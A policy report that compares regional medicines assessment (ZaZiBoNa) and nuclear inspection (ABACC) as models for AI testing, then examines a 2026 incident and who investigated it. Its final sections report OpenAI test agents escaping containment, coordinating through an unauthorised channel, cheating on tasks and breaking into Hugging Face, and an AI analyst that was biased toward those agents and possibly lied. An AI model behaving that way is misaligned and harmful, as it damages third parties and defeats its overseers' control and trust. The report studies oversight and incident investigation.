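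A Nordic-Baltic centre would give Iceland a vote on priorities and a permanent place for its specialists to work. If the eight countries split an annual budget of $10 million equally, each would pay $1.25 million. Iceland would pay far less if contributions were based on population. But Iceland would have to wait for its neighbours to agree on a host, a director and a programme. The centre would also start without Britain's experience or its relationships with developers.

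The international network costs less than either, and much of its guidance is public. However, it offers little to a country that needs a test run at short notice, and it has not added a member since its founding.

Iceland could combine the first two by having the Nordic-Baltic centre form the partnership with Britain. This would save the British institute from managing eight separate agreements, and the centre could keep the knowledge when staff left. But Britain may tell one trusted government things it wouldn't tell a centre answering to eight, since each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. The centre could reduce that risk by giving sensitive findings only to a few security-cleared staff and sending its members a short warning without the technical details. Its members would then have to act on warnings without most of their officials seeing the evidence.

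## Shared assessment of medicines in southern Africa

Medicines regulators in southern Africa have shared technical work since 2013, but each country still makes its own decisions. Their scheme, ZaZiBoNa, is named after its founders, Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia. The name also means "look to the future" in Nyanja.

Companies can't sell a medicine in these countries until the national regulator registers it. Officials first assess the dossier, the company's file of evidence on the medicine's quality, safety and effectiveness. *Evaluating the Success of ZaZiBoNa* (Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues, 2020) describes the problems the four regulators shared: long backlogs, high staff turnover, too little money and few people who could assess complex products. Many of the same dossiers were waiting in all four countries, and the first joint assessment session, in Windhoek in October 2013,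 started with those.

ZaZiBoNa is based on an agreement that regulators sign to join, not on a treaty. The group gives scientific opinions that no country has to follow. According to Sithole and colleagues, countries joined quickly because they kept their fees and their control over decisions. Health ministers from the Southern African Development Community (SADC), which now has 16 members, endorsed the scheme in 2014.

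All 16 countries now take part in some form. *Comparison of Three Regional Medicines Regulatory Harmonisation Initiatives in Africa* lists nine active members, five non-active members and two observers. The active members are the four founders, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Malawi, Mozambique, South Africa and Tanzania. To be active, a country needs a law on registering medicines and its own staff to assess dossiers and inspect factories.

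### From application to decision

Until 2025, an application went through six steps:

1. *Application.* A company sent the same dossier to at least two active countries, paid each one's fee and agreed in writing to a joint assessment.
2. *First assessment.* A coordinator from Zimbabwe's regulator chose one country to write the first assessment.
3. *Second assessment.* Another country reviewed the dossier too, and the World Health Organization (WHO) checked the quality of both reports.
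4. *Joint meeting.* Assessors from the active countries met every three months to discuss the reports and agree on a single list of questions for the company.
5. *Recommendation.* The group recommended for or against the medicine, usually after two rounds of assessment.
6. *National decision.* Each country checked its own requirements, such as those for labels, and decided whether to register the medicine.

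In July 2025 the regulators opened a route in which they assess a medicine jointly and give the company their opinion before it applies to any country, according to *Call For Expression of Interest in The ZAZIBONA Centralised Pathway*, a notice from Botswana's medicines regulator, BoMRA. The heads of the national regulators have promised in writing to decide within 90 days on any application that comes with a positive opinion.

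BoMRA's *Guideline on Submission of Applications for Registration* (2025) shows that shared assessment leaves little work for a national regulator. The company submits the group's recommendation, the questions it received and its answers. It also signs a declaration that the dossier is the one the group assessed, which matters because some manufacturers used to send different versions to different countries. Botswana's officials check that the submission is complete and then assess only the country-specific part, such as forms and labels.

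### Inspecting factories together

The regulators also share inspections of the factories that make the medicines. A team normally has a lead inspector, a second inspector and an observer, each from a different country. Countries with qualified inspectors take turns filling the first two roles, and a weaker agency can learn on the job by sending the observer.

Inspectors make four trips a year and visit two factories on each. Manufacturers pay the cost. The team consults the scheme's other inspectors on its report, and the manufacturer can correct problems before the inspectors reach a joint verdict. The process takes about 90 days.

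Inspectors normally skip factories in rich markets such as the United States and the EU. They may review paperwork instead of visiting a site if the WHO or a strict regulator has already visited it. By September 2019 they had inspected 38 sites and done 19 paperwork reviews.

### What happened to the applications

By October 2019 the group had considered 289 medicines and finished with 203 of them. It recommended 56 percent of those and advised against 20 percent, and companies withdrew the other 24 percent.

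The regulators aimed for a median of nine months from the start of the joint assessment to a recommendation, including the time companies took to answer questions. The median was five months in 2014, nine in each year from 2015 to 2017, 18 in 2018 and nine in the first ten months of 2019. Some countries sent the group's questions to companies late or not at all, and most tracked applications by hand.

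The scheme seems to have handled fewer medicines in later years. SADC (2024) counted just over 350 in the first ten years, which leaves about 60 for the last four. The counts may not use quite the same definition, and the pandemic fell in those four years. But four of the nine active regulators also named a low or falling number of applications as a problem in 2021.

ZaZiBoNa accounted for a small share of medicine registrations even in Zimbabwe, whose regulator coordinates it. *Evaluation of the Regulatory Review Process in Zimbabwe* reports a share of 11 percent in 2017 and 2019, and 4 percent in 2018.

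A recommendation helps patients only if countries act on it. A 2025 study by Dube-Mwedzi and Suleman examined whether they did so in the scheme's first five years. Its abstract appears in Medical Brief's *SADC harmonised medicines regulatory initiative a lesson for Africa*. By June 2022, seven national regulators had registered 152 of the 235 medicines assessed, or 65 percent. The median time from recommendation to registration was five months, against a target of three, with a range of four to 14.

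The 65 percent is only a rough measure of how often countries followed the advice, because the group will have advised against some of the 235 medicines it assessed. The figure also doesn't show how many of the seven countries registered each medicine.

National procedures explain part of the delay. *Evaluation of the Review Models and Approval Timelines* compared six of the regulators and found that South Africa aimed to complete the final authorisation step in 14 days, while Mozambique took more than 180. East Africa's similar scheme has the same weakness. *Eight years of the East African Community Medicines Regulatory Harmonization initiative* reports that some manufacturers waited over a year for national registration after a positive joint assessment.

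Most of this evidence comes from people close to the scheme. Sithole and Mahlangu are affiliated with Zimbabwe's regulator, and Dube-Mwedzi coordinates the SADC programme that includes ZaZiBoNa, according to PharmaReg AfriSummit. They have published many unflattering results, which makes their work more believable, but there is little outside research. An April 2026 review, *Pharmaceutical regulatory harmonization in Africa*, found material on ZaZiBoNa in only four of its 19 sources. All the evaluations described here cover the older procedure, so they can't show whether the 2025 route is faster.

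### What regulators and companies thought

Regulators and pharmaceutical companies answered almost the same questions in two surveys from 2021. For *Regulatory Authority Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency* (Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues, 2022), one official at each of the nine active regulators filled in a questionnaire, and the head of the agency approved the answers. For *Pharmaceutical Industry Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency* (Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues, 2022), 19 of the 23 companies invited replied, most of them foreign makers of generics, which are copies of existing medicines.

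| Agreed that | Regulators (of 9) | Companies (of 19) |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators share information better | 9 | 16 |
| Companies save time by getting one list of questions | 9 | 16 |
| The scheme shortens approval times | 2 | 14 |
| The scheme lowers medicine prices | 2 | 2 |
| The lack of central submission and tracking is a problem | 8 | 18 |
| Countries' uneven speed in acting on recommendations is a problem for companies | 3 | 14 |
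| A regional unit to receive and track applications is the best next step | 8 | 15 |

The two sides disagree most about speed. By December 2021 the median time to a recommendation was 12 months, excluding the national step. Adding the five months that Dube-Mwedzi and Suleman found for that step gives roughly 17 months, though adding medians is only approximate. The joint route was therefore probably quicker for countries whose own procedures took more than 650 days (about 21 months) in 2020, and probably slower for those that had cut their own times to around 12 months.

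Companies were also far more likely than regulators to complain about uneven follow-through, as would be expected, since the regulators cause it. If one country did not cooperate, a company had nowhere to complain.

All nine regulators said that training through ZaZiBoNa had improved their assessors' work. SADC reports that more than 150 staff received training in the scheme's first decade. This training matters for small regulators like Namibia's, which had 17 staff in 2021. Eight were assessors, and six of them took part in the scheme.

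Training and assessment can interfere with each other, however. Some countries sent inexperienced assessors to joint assessments because their experienced ones were busy, and Sithole and colleagues recommend keeping training and assessment separate. Eight regulators said they had too few staff, and five complained that the work was unevenly shared. The Democratic Republic of Congo had 75 assessors but assigned only four to the scheme, while Zimbabwe assigned all 20 of its assessors.

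Each joint recommendation cost $2,768 in the first five years, according to Dube-Mwedzi and Suleman. That is very cheap, but the figure may leave out the salaries that national regulators pay anyway. Host countries pay for meetings, but donors, including the World Bank, the Gates Foundation, the EU and Germany, have paid for much of the wider programme. Only three of the 19 companies thought the countries' own contributions gave the scheme a lasting source of money.

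All nine regulators and 15 of the companies said a regional medicines authority would be the best long-term answer, if the law allowed it. Three companies opposed the idea, some because they expected it to raise costs.

### The African Medicines Agency

African governments have meanwhile set up a body for the whole continent, the African Medicines Agency (AMA), which, unlike the southern African scheme, has a treaty. According to *Charting a new course*, the African Union adopted the treaty in February 2019, and it took effect in November 2021 after 15 countries had ratified it. The paper lists joint reviews of dossiers and factory inspections among the agency's tasks.

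ZaZiBoNa's founders held their first session in the year they set up the scheme. The AMA began operating only in October 2025, more than six years after its treaty was adopted, according to allAfrica's *L'Agence africaine du médicament franchit une nouvelle étape* (2026). By late October 2026, 34 of the African Union's 55 members had ratified the treaty, according to allAfrica's *African Countries Must Act On the Call to Ratify the Ama Treaty* (2026).

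The agency leaves decisions to individual countries. Its director-general, Delese Mimi Darko, wrote in *Building Africa's Pharmaceutical Future Starts With Regulation* (The New Times, 2026) that reducing fragmentation does not mean replacing national regulators or removing national sovereignty. The AMA therefore uses ZaZiBoNa's basic method on a larger scale and with a firmer legal basis.

In 2020, Sithole and colleagues described a proposal for the African Medicines Agency (AMA) to assess new and complex medicines, with regional schemes such as ZaZiBoNa serving as its technical working groups. That would leave ZaZiBoNa with generics, which already made up 95 percent of its applications to October 2019. The AMA now has seven expert committees, including one for vaccines and biological products, according to Cameroon Tribune's *Production de médicaments*.

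In February 2026, South Africa's medicines regulator, SAHPRA, announced that it would rely on assessments by the African Medicines Agency (SAHPRA's *African Medicines Agency (AMA) Continental Listing Procedure* (2026)). Later that month, it published a similar notice for ZaZiBoNa's new route (SAHPRA 2026).

The AMA may also take over some of ZaZiBoNa's training. On 27 October 2026, the AMA opened a centre in Kigali to identify skills gaps and coordinate training (allAfrica's *African Medicines Agency Opens Key Regulatory Hubs in Kigali* (2026)). National regulators could then send beginners to Kigali and reserve joint assessments for experienced staff.

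With more routes available, companies will choose the fastest. Ten of the 19 companies surveyed in 2021 already had little reason to use ZaZiBoNa because individual countries offered quicker options, such as relying on approval by a strict foreign regulator. Zambia's regulator, which has about 150 people, approved the HIV drug lenacapavir in 12 days (McAleese, 2026, *How Zambia Approved an HIV Drug in 12 Days*).

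### Using the method for AI

Countries could test AI products the way they assess medicines, without new treaty powers. For the Chichewa translation app from the discussion of African AI proposals, Malawi's testers could write the first report and Zambia's the second. Mozambique's testers could join them to agree on a recommendation, and each health ministry would then decide whether to buy the app. The second team should rerun part of the test as well as read the first report, because South Korea and Singapore got very different scores for the same AI agents. A country with only one or two testers could take part and learn from the others, as Namibia does with medicines.

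Regional AI-safety centres would find access harder to arrange than medicines regulators do. Drug companies hand over their data because they can't sell without registration, and letting several regulators share it adds little work for them. Outside the EU, most AI developers face no such condition, so testers would usually have only the public version or whatever access a buyer's contract secured.

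The AI testers would also face less familiar products. A generic contains a known drug, so assessors can compare it with the original. Several countries can read the same dossier because it follows an international format. A frontier model has no original to match and no standard dossier. ZaZiBoNa's record with new medicines is also less encouraging. *What makes joint assessment procedures attractive to the innovative industry* reports that none of the surveyed companies that develop new medicines had received a joint assessment within the set time. Joint assessment probably suits a chatbot built on a well-studied model better than it suits the newest model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

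Updates are a bigger difficulty. Regulators register a particular medicine, and its maker needs permission for significant changes. The continental procedure that preceded the AMA's has a separate type of application for them, according to a guideline from AUDA-NEPAD, the African Union's development agency. An AI developer, however, can change a model overnight without telling the clinics that use it. A nine-month assessment followed by a 90-day national decision could easily end with advice on a version that no longer exists.

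An AI scheme would therefore need to finish each assessment in weeks and set an expiry date for each recommendation. Buyers could require developers to announce updates, so that testers could rerun a small part of the original test after each one. Testers would repeat the whole assessment only if the results had changed.

Countries should also agree at the start how soon they will act on a recommendation. ZaZiBoNa had a 90-day target for years, and some members missed it. The written promise from the heads of the regulators is firmer, but there is no penalty for breaking it. Publishing each country's response times would at least show companies and patients where recommendations were being delayed.

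## Nuclear inspection by Brazil and Argentina

Brazil and Argentina share more of their work than southern Africa's medicines regulators do. In 1991 they set up a treaty body, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), to inspect nuclear sites in both countries and check that nobody diverts uranium or plutonium to weapons. ABACC has no power to punish either country.

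### From rivalry to inspection

In the 1970s and early 1980s, Brazil and Argentina had military governments that expanded their nuclear programmes and would not rule out building a bomb. Brazil began a covert weapons programme in 1975 and abandoned it in the late 1980s, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005). Argentina secretly built a plant to enrich uranium and revealed it in 1983.

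Engineers in Brazil and Argentina learned to trust each other before their leaders did. *ABACC to the future* (Dunlap, 2022) traces informal meetings of experts to a 1980 cooperation agreement. After both countries returned to civilian rule, their presidents declared in 1985 that they would use nuclear technology only for peaceful purposes. A joint group of experts then met every 120 days, alternating between the two countries, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

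Brazil and Argentina began inspecting each other's nuclear facilities before their joint agency, ABACC, existed. A participant quoted in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Afternoon Session* recalled that the original plan was for each country's nuclear commission to inspect the other country, without a new organisation. In January 1991 the two governments exchanged lists of their facilities and nuclear material and started inspecting on that basis. In July they signed the treaty that created ABACC.

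That December the two countries and ABACC signed a four-party agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks nuclear programmes worldwide. It took effect in March 1994. The *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991), an unofficial copy published by the Centre for International Law, requires ABACC and the IAEA to avoid duplicating each other's work but to reach their own conclusions. Each pays its own costs, and the IAEA also pays for any extra measurements or samples its inspectors request.

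### An inspection step by step

Inspectors work much like auditors, except that they count nuclear material instead of money:

1. *Declare.* The companies and laboratories that run the sites record how much material they receive, produce, ship and lose. ABACC collects reports based on these records, keeps central accounts and sends the IAEA an update every month.
2. *Plan.* ABACC and the IAEA schedule inspections together. In a 2024 conference paper, Fabio Dias (2024) explains that the frequency depends on the type of site, how much material it holds and handles, and how long it would take to convert the material for a weapon.
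3. *Brief the team.* The inspectors visit ABACC to learn about the site and collect measuring equipment and metal seals. ABACC sends Argentines to Brazilian sites and Brazilians to Argentine ones.
4. *Check the site.* With the operator present, the inspectors compare the site's records with the declared accounts, measure the material, and check seals and cameras. When both agencies need samples, they take them together from the same randomly chosen items.
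5. *Report.* The inspectors make a first assessment of the results and write a report, which ABACC shares with the IAEA. Laboratories in the two countries analyse ABACC's samples, and those from Brazil may go to Argentina or vice versa.
6. *Conclude.* ABACC and the IAEA separately decide whether the evidence supports the declared accounts.

For example, suppose a plant starts the year with 1,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 500 and ships 490. It should have 1,010 kilograms left. If inspectors measure 1,008, two kilograms are unaccounted for. Measurement error could explain that gap if the measurements are accurate only to within three kilograms, but a gap of 20 kilograms would need another explanation.

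The IAEA can't simply adopt ABACC's results, because the agreement requires it to make independent measurements and observations. If it can't verify that no material has gone to weapons, its governing board can report the problem to the UN Security Council.

### A small staff and a hundred part-time inspectors

ABACC has twelve professional officers, six from each country, and eleven support staff, according to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). A commission with two members from each country oversees them. The two top officers, one from each country, swap the posts of secretary and deputy every year.

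ABACC's inspectors normally work in the two countries' nuclear industries, and it calls them in for particular missions instead of employing them permanently. In 2024 it had 100 inspectors on its list and used 55. They worked 543 inspector-days, about what two or three full-time employees could work in a year.

ABACC's budget is about $5 million a year, which the two countries split equally, according to Dunlap. This budget is half of what the American AI centre gets. ABACC saves money by using existing laboratories and sharing equipment with the IAEA. For instance, the two agencies share surveillance systems at the sites, where ABACC owns 47 of the 80 cameras.

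Inspectors carried out 112 inspections in 2024, 17 of them unannounced, and made another 61 visits to check the design of facilities. ABACC found no evidence that either country had broken its commitments. The number of inspections has been fairly steady. ABACC's secretary, Marco Marzo, reported 108 for 2023, and ABACC counts 119 for 2025, when it had 75 facilities to cover.

### The dispute over Brazil's centrifuges

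The hardest public test of these arrangements came in 2004, when Brazil was preparing to open an enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. The plant uses centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to increase the share of the type of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. With changes, a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb.

When IAEA inspectors arrived in April, they could monitor uranium entering and leaving the plant, but Brazilian officials would not let them see many of the centrifuge parts. The IAEA wanted a better view to be sure that nobody was diverting material to a weapons programme. Brazil said it was protecting industrial secrets. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil as Litmus Test* reports that the centrifuges used two magnetic bearings instead of one, which Brazil considered a valuable commercial advantage. Brazil also reportedly feared that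 two hours' notice of an inspection would leave too little time to cover the sensitive parts.

Brazil's foreign ministry defended the country's nuclear programme in a statement carried by Agência Brasil (2004). It said that the programme had complied with ABACC and IAEA safeguards since 1994 and that nobody had ever doubted Brazil's compliance with its treaties.

The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* argued that Brazil was more likely hiding where its centrifuge design came from. It cited evidence that Karl-Heinz Schaab, a German engineer wanted at home for selling centrifuge blueprints to Iraq, had also helped Brazil. If so, a close look at the machines might have shown that Brazil had used designs from Urenco, a European enrichment company. That would have been embarrassing but would not have meant that Brazil was building a bomb.

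The two sides agreed to limit what inspectors could see. On 19 October Brazil let them view the centrifuges' pipes and valves but kept the other parts behind panels. The inspectors returned in mid-November, and on 25 November the IAEA's director-general, Mohamed ElBaradei, announced an agreement in principle that would allow "credible inspections" while protecting commercially sensitive information. Brazil could apparently keep the bearings in the plant's first section covered. It inaugurated the plant in May 2006, according to Morrison's *Brazil’s Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present*.

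This compromise made technical sense because inspectors needed only to measure the uranium going in and out and to see how the pipes connected the machines, which affects how highly a plant can enrich. They didn't need to know how a bearing worked. The four-party agreement already allowed a similar approach, in which a country can ask for a separate accounting area around a secret process and inspectors measure whatever crosses its boundary. The IAEA must also be willing to study especially sensitive designs at the country's or ABACC's premises, without taking copies away.

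Timing also helped, because Brazil wanted to start the plant and needed an agreed inspection method first, so a long delay would have hurt it. ABACC's part in the settlement is less clear. The Arms Control Association describes a deal between Brazil and the IAEA and doesn't mention ABACC.

Brazil's planned nuclear-powered submarine will raise the secrecy problem again. The four-party agreement lets a country put submarine fuel under special procedures. The country must tell the IAEA how much fuel is involved and promise not to use it for weapons, but it doesn't have to reveal classified information about the submarine.

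### Can neighbours be trusted to inspect each other?

Two governments that inspect each other could agree to overlook each other's violations. Brazil and Argentina appoint ABACC's commission and nominate its inspectors, who work in the industry they inspect. An Argentine inspector who is strict in Brazil may expect Brazilian inspectors to be just as strict in Argentina. The two governments also share an interest in keeping outsiders away from technology that each spent decades developing.

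ABACC's clean record doesn't prove that there were no violations, because the record would look the same if inspectors had missed them all. Checking accounts of nuclear material can show that declared material is still there, but it is much less effective at finding secret sites or undeclared material. The IAEA's Additional Protocol, which countries can choose to sign, gives the agency's inspectors more information and wider access to help find these, but Brazil and Argentina long declined to join.

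In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control exports of nuclear technology, nevertheless accepted the four-party agreement as an alternative to the protocol, according to a document on the Cyber Policy Portal. *The NSG decision on sensitive nuclear transfers* (Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich, 2012) calls the two countries' inspection model strict and notes that the IAEA takes part in it. At ABACC's thirtieth anniversary, the IAEA's director-general, Rafael Grossi, called ABACC a great achievement but said that both nuclear programmes had grown and would benefit from "a commensurate safeguards approach", which was probably a polite request for stronger inspections.

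Supporters can point out that rivals have good reason to inspect each other carefully, since few countries would have more to fear from a Brazilian bomb than Argentina. ABACC's inspectors may also notice things that outsiders miss. Sonia Fernández Moreno, one of ABACC's directors, told Dunlap that its inspectors know the technical details of the sites they visit, while IAEA inspectors may not.

The IAEA's separate check is the best answer to the worry about collusion. To hide a diversion from declared stocks, Brazil and Argentina would have to corrupt ABACC and also deceive IAEA inspectors, who take their own measurements. ABACC is therefore a good precedent for regional inspection with a strong outside check, but not for regional inspection alone.

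The model has also not spread. Antonio Oliveira, then ABACC's Argentine secretary, told the news agency IPS that it could help the Middle East, the Koreas, or India and Pakistan, but none of them has copied it. Few pairs of rivals meet all three conditions that Fernández and another director, Orpet Peixoto, told Dunlap were necessary: compatible technical systems, political and military trust, and a willingness to accept strict inspections.

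### What could carry over to AI

Countries could use ABACC's method of crossed inspections for AI systems in public services. Kenya and Uganda, for instance, could each list the systems their hospitals and benefits offices use, then send testers to check the other's. The testers could keep their ordinary jobs in universities and government and work for the regional centre a few weeks a year. They shouldn't come from AI companies, because they might be testing their employer's product or a competitor's.

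This would make it harder for a ministry to hide a bad result. But Uganda has much less reason to fear a faulty Kenyan benefits system than Argentina had to fear a Brazilian bomb, so its testers might hold back criticism to be polite. A team from a third country could repeat some of the tests to discourage this.

The Resende compromise offers a way to examine AI models while keeping their weights secret. A developer could let testers work on its premises, send the model any prompt and read the relevant logs. Under the four-party agreement, Brazil and Argentina can reject individual IAEA inspectors, but the IAEA's board can step in if repeated refusals threaten to block inspections. A regional AI centre could similarly let its members and developers object to a tester without letting them stop the test.

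Limited access reveals less about an AI model than about an enrichment plant. Uranium doesn't multiply or vanish inside a covered machine, so inspectors can learn a lot about what happened inside by measuring what goes in and what comes out. But a model may behave well on every prompt the testers try and badly on the next one, or behave differently when it detects a test. Testers without access to the weights may therefore miss evidence they need.

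A model's abilities can't be weighed or counted as nuclear material can. Testers can count the tasks a model completes, but they have no inventory of the abilities they have missed, and a better prompt may later reveal a new one. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so inspectors wouldn't find anything missing. Computing hardware is easier to track. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and estimate how much training they could support, but this wouldn't show what the finished model can do.

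A standing link to a global body would be useful, but AI has no equivalent of the IAEA. The liaison committee set up under the four-party agreement brings together ABACC, the IAEA and officials from both countries, and last met on 3 November 2026. The international network of AI institutes could hold similar meetings and agree on methods, but it has no inspectors and no board to which it could report a refusal. Its members are also limited in what they can safely share. A regional centre and an outside institute could still run the same prompts independently and publish separate conclusions, much as ABACC and the IAEA analyse samples from the same items.

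Location is a bigger obstacle. Brazil and Argentina could open their nuclear sites to inspectors because those sites were on their own territory. Most regions have no frontier AI developer. Neighbours who agreed to inspect each other would gain access to local data centres, locally built models and public services, but not to the laboratories in California where many of the most capable models are developed.

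## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and who investigated it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The two companies did most of the investigating themselves, with help from security specialists and three outside researchers. The only regional body known to have followed up was the EU's AI Office, which sent OpenAI questions.

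OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability and had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see how much the agents could do. Many looked for ways to cheat, which led them to Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages through a channel they weren't supposed to have. About 700 of them joined the attack.

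The agents reached some of Hugging Face's production systems and took credentials, a limited amount of internal data and four private collections of code. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts, and OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. No human directed the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

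### Who noticed and who told whom

Hugging Face was the first to make the breach public, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. The company said it had detected an intrusion by an autonomous AI system earlier that week. It had told law enforcement and brought in forensic specialists, but it didn't know whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

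The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's August technical report and Dempsey's October legal analysis, *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI staff to the hacking test; on-call staff advise that it can continue |
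| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal service and shuts it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents breach Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 19 July | A new alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
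| 3 August | Fifteen state attorneys general ask OpenAI to preserve its records |
| 20 August | Alabama's attorney general issues a subpoena |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside researchers publish separate reports |
| 30 September | California's attorney general issues a subpoena |

OpenAI discovered its connection to the Hugging Face breach partly by luck. The alert on 19 July concerned agents moving through OpenAI's own network, which had played no part in the breach. While investigating the alert, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. Hugging Face's evidence also included the name of an OpenAI server. An investigator with access to both companies' evidence might have linked the two cases sooner.

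In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) gave a simpler account, saying that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The August report was franker and acknowledged that early signals could have triggered a faster response, and that the leaders handling the problem on 5 July hadn't understood why the message board mattered. Another team at the company had first seen an agent using a message board about six weeks earlier.

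### The outside investigation

OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help check its findings. It also let in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI-safety organisations. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis.

The researchers received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data. They also couldn't question the main model involved, a research prototype, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

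The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did they have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the design of the test contribute?

OpenAI asked for the last question. It also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first signs in May and the later intrusion into its own network. The researchers agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, how the behaviour arose in training, or the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted it.

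The original plan was for only two days on site. The researchers began with about 285 transcripts, and OpenAI supplied most of the rest for their final visit in August, after the researchers pointed out gaps. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt as writing that their understanding of events "shifted greatly" as a result. If they had stopped after two days, they would have published a noticeably different account.

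The three researchers had far too much material to read, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. METR found that Sol made mistakes and was often biased towards the agents it was reviewing, and METR could not rule out that Sol had lied. The researchers checked samples by hand, but METR is still less confident in these findings than in those from simpler incidents.

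Jackson and Ford credit OpenAI with inviting outsiders but object that it "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". METR acknowledged that it feared discouraging companies from inviting investigators and that this affected some of its drafting decisions, but it stood by its conclusions. It also said that OpenAI was very forthcoming and that the exercise was a strong precedent.

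The researchers learned a great deal about what the agents did, but they had agreed not to ask why OpenAI let the tests continue after the alerts in June and July. OpenAI attributed the agents' behaviour partly to impossible tasks and to training that had reinforced some kinds of cheating, but METR did not check those claims. When OpenAI published its report, it was still reviewing how its staff had responded.

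### Why California did not require a report

California officials decided that SB 53, the state's law on reporting AI incidents, didn't cover this one. The law requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Jonathan Snow, an official from the office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The law covers a limited set of events outside evaluations, such as dangerous deception by a model, injury or death. The hack happened during an evaluation of OpenAI's agents, and nobody was hurt. Lawmakers had also narrowed the bill before passing it, so that some categories cover only incidents that "actually result in harm", according to a California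 State Assembly analysis.

Exempting a model's misbehaviour from reporting makes sense when it happens inside a test designed to provoke it, because companies would otherwise have to report their safety research to the emergency services. The exemption makes much less sense once the model has broken into another company's systems.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that an earlier bill of his, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. That bill would also have required annual outside audits of the companies' safety practices. Wiener has an obvious interest in defending his bill, but OpenAI, which had opposed it, now wants SB 53 strengthened too.

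A foreign investigator might have learned little even from a compulsory report. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a report must include the date and nature of the incident and whether it involved a frontier model. The state can pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but foreign governments and regional bodies are not listed as recipients.

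California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could still act under other laws. A subpoena can force OpenAI to hand over records that METR could only request. But such legal inquiries examine whether OpenAI broke the law and are not safety investigations. Mission Local reports that members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail".

### What followed from OpenAI's notice to the EU

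OpenAI reported the incident to the EU's AI Office, but it is unclear whether it had to. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), point out that the attack caused none of the harms in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. The European Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but it isn't binding. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI did have to report this incident but warns that companies may not have to report future ones.

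Lawyers also dispute whether the Act applies at all, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act's exemption for research models could apply to the prototype behind most of the attack, which OpenAI never intended to release. The Office's strongest legal claim may therefore concern GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does offer to customers but which was the model least involved. Greenblatt (2026) estimates in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that it accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity.

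The notice led to further questions. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), published on 14 October, reported that the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations. The Office had decided that the documents the companies provided voluntarily were insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes the Commission's Henna Virkkunen as saying that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

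"Investigation" may be too strong a word, because a request for information is the mildest of the Office's powers and Virkkunen did not announce an evaluation of either company's models. It is unclear whether OpenAI notified the Office before or after its public statement.

### Other incidents and how to count them

Several more cases came to light after July:

- *Anthropic* disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.
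- *OpenAI* found that an agent had breached the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal in June.
- *Google's* Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it.
- *Meta* disclosed unauthorised access to outside systems by its agents.

Mission Local also cites a Reuters report that linked OpenAI to agents that hijacked a German website in May.

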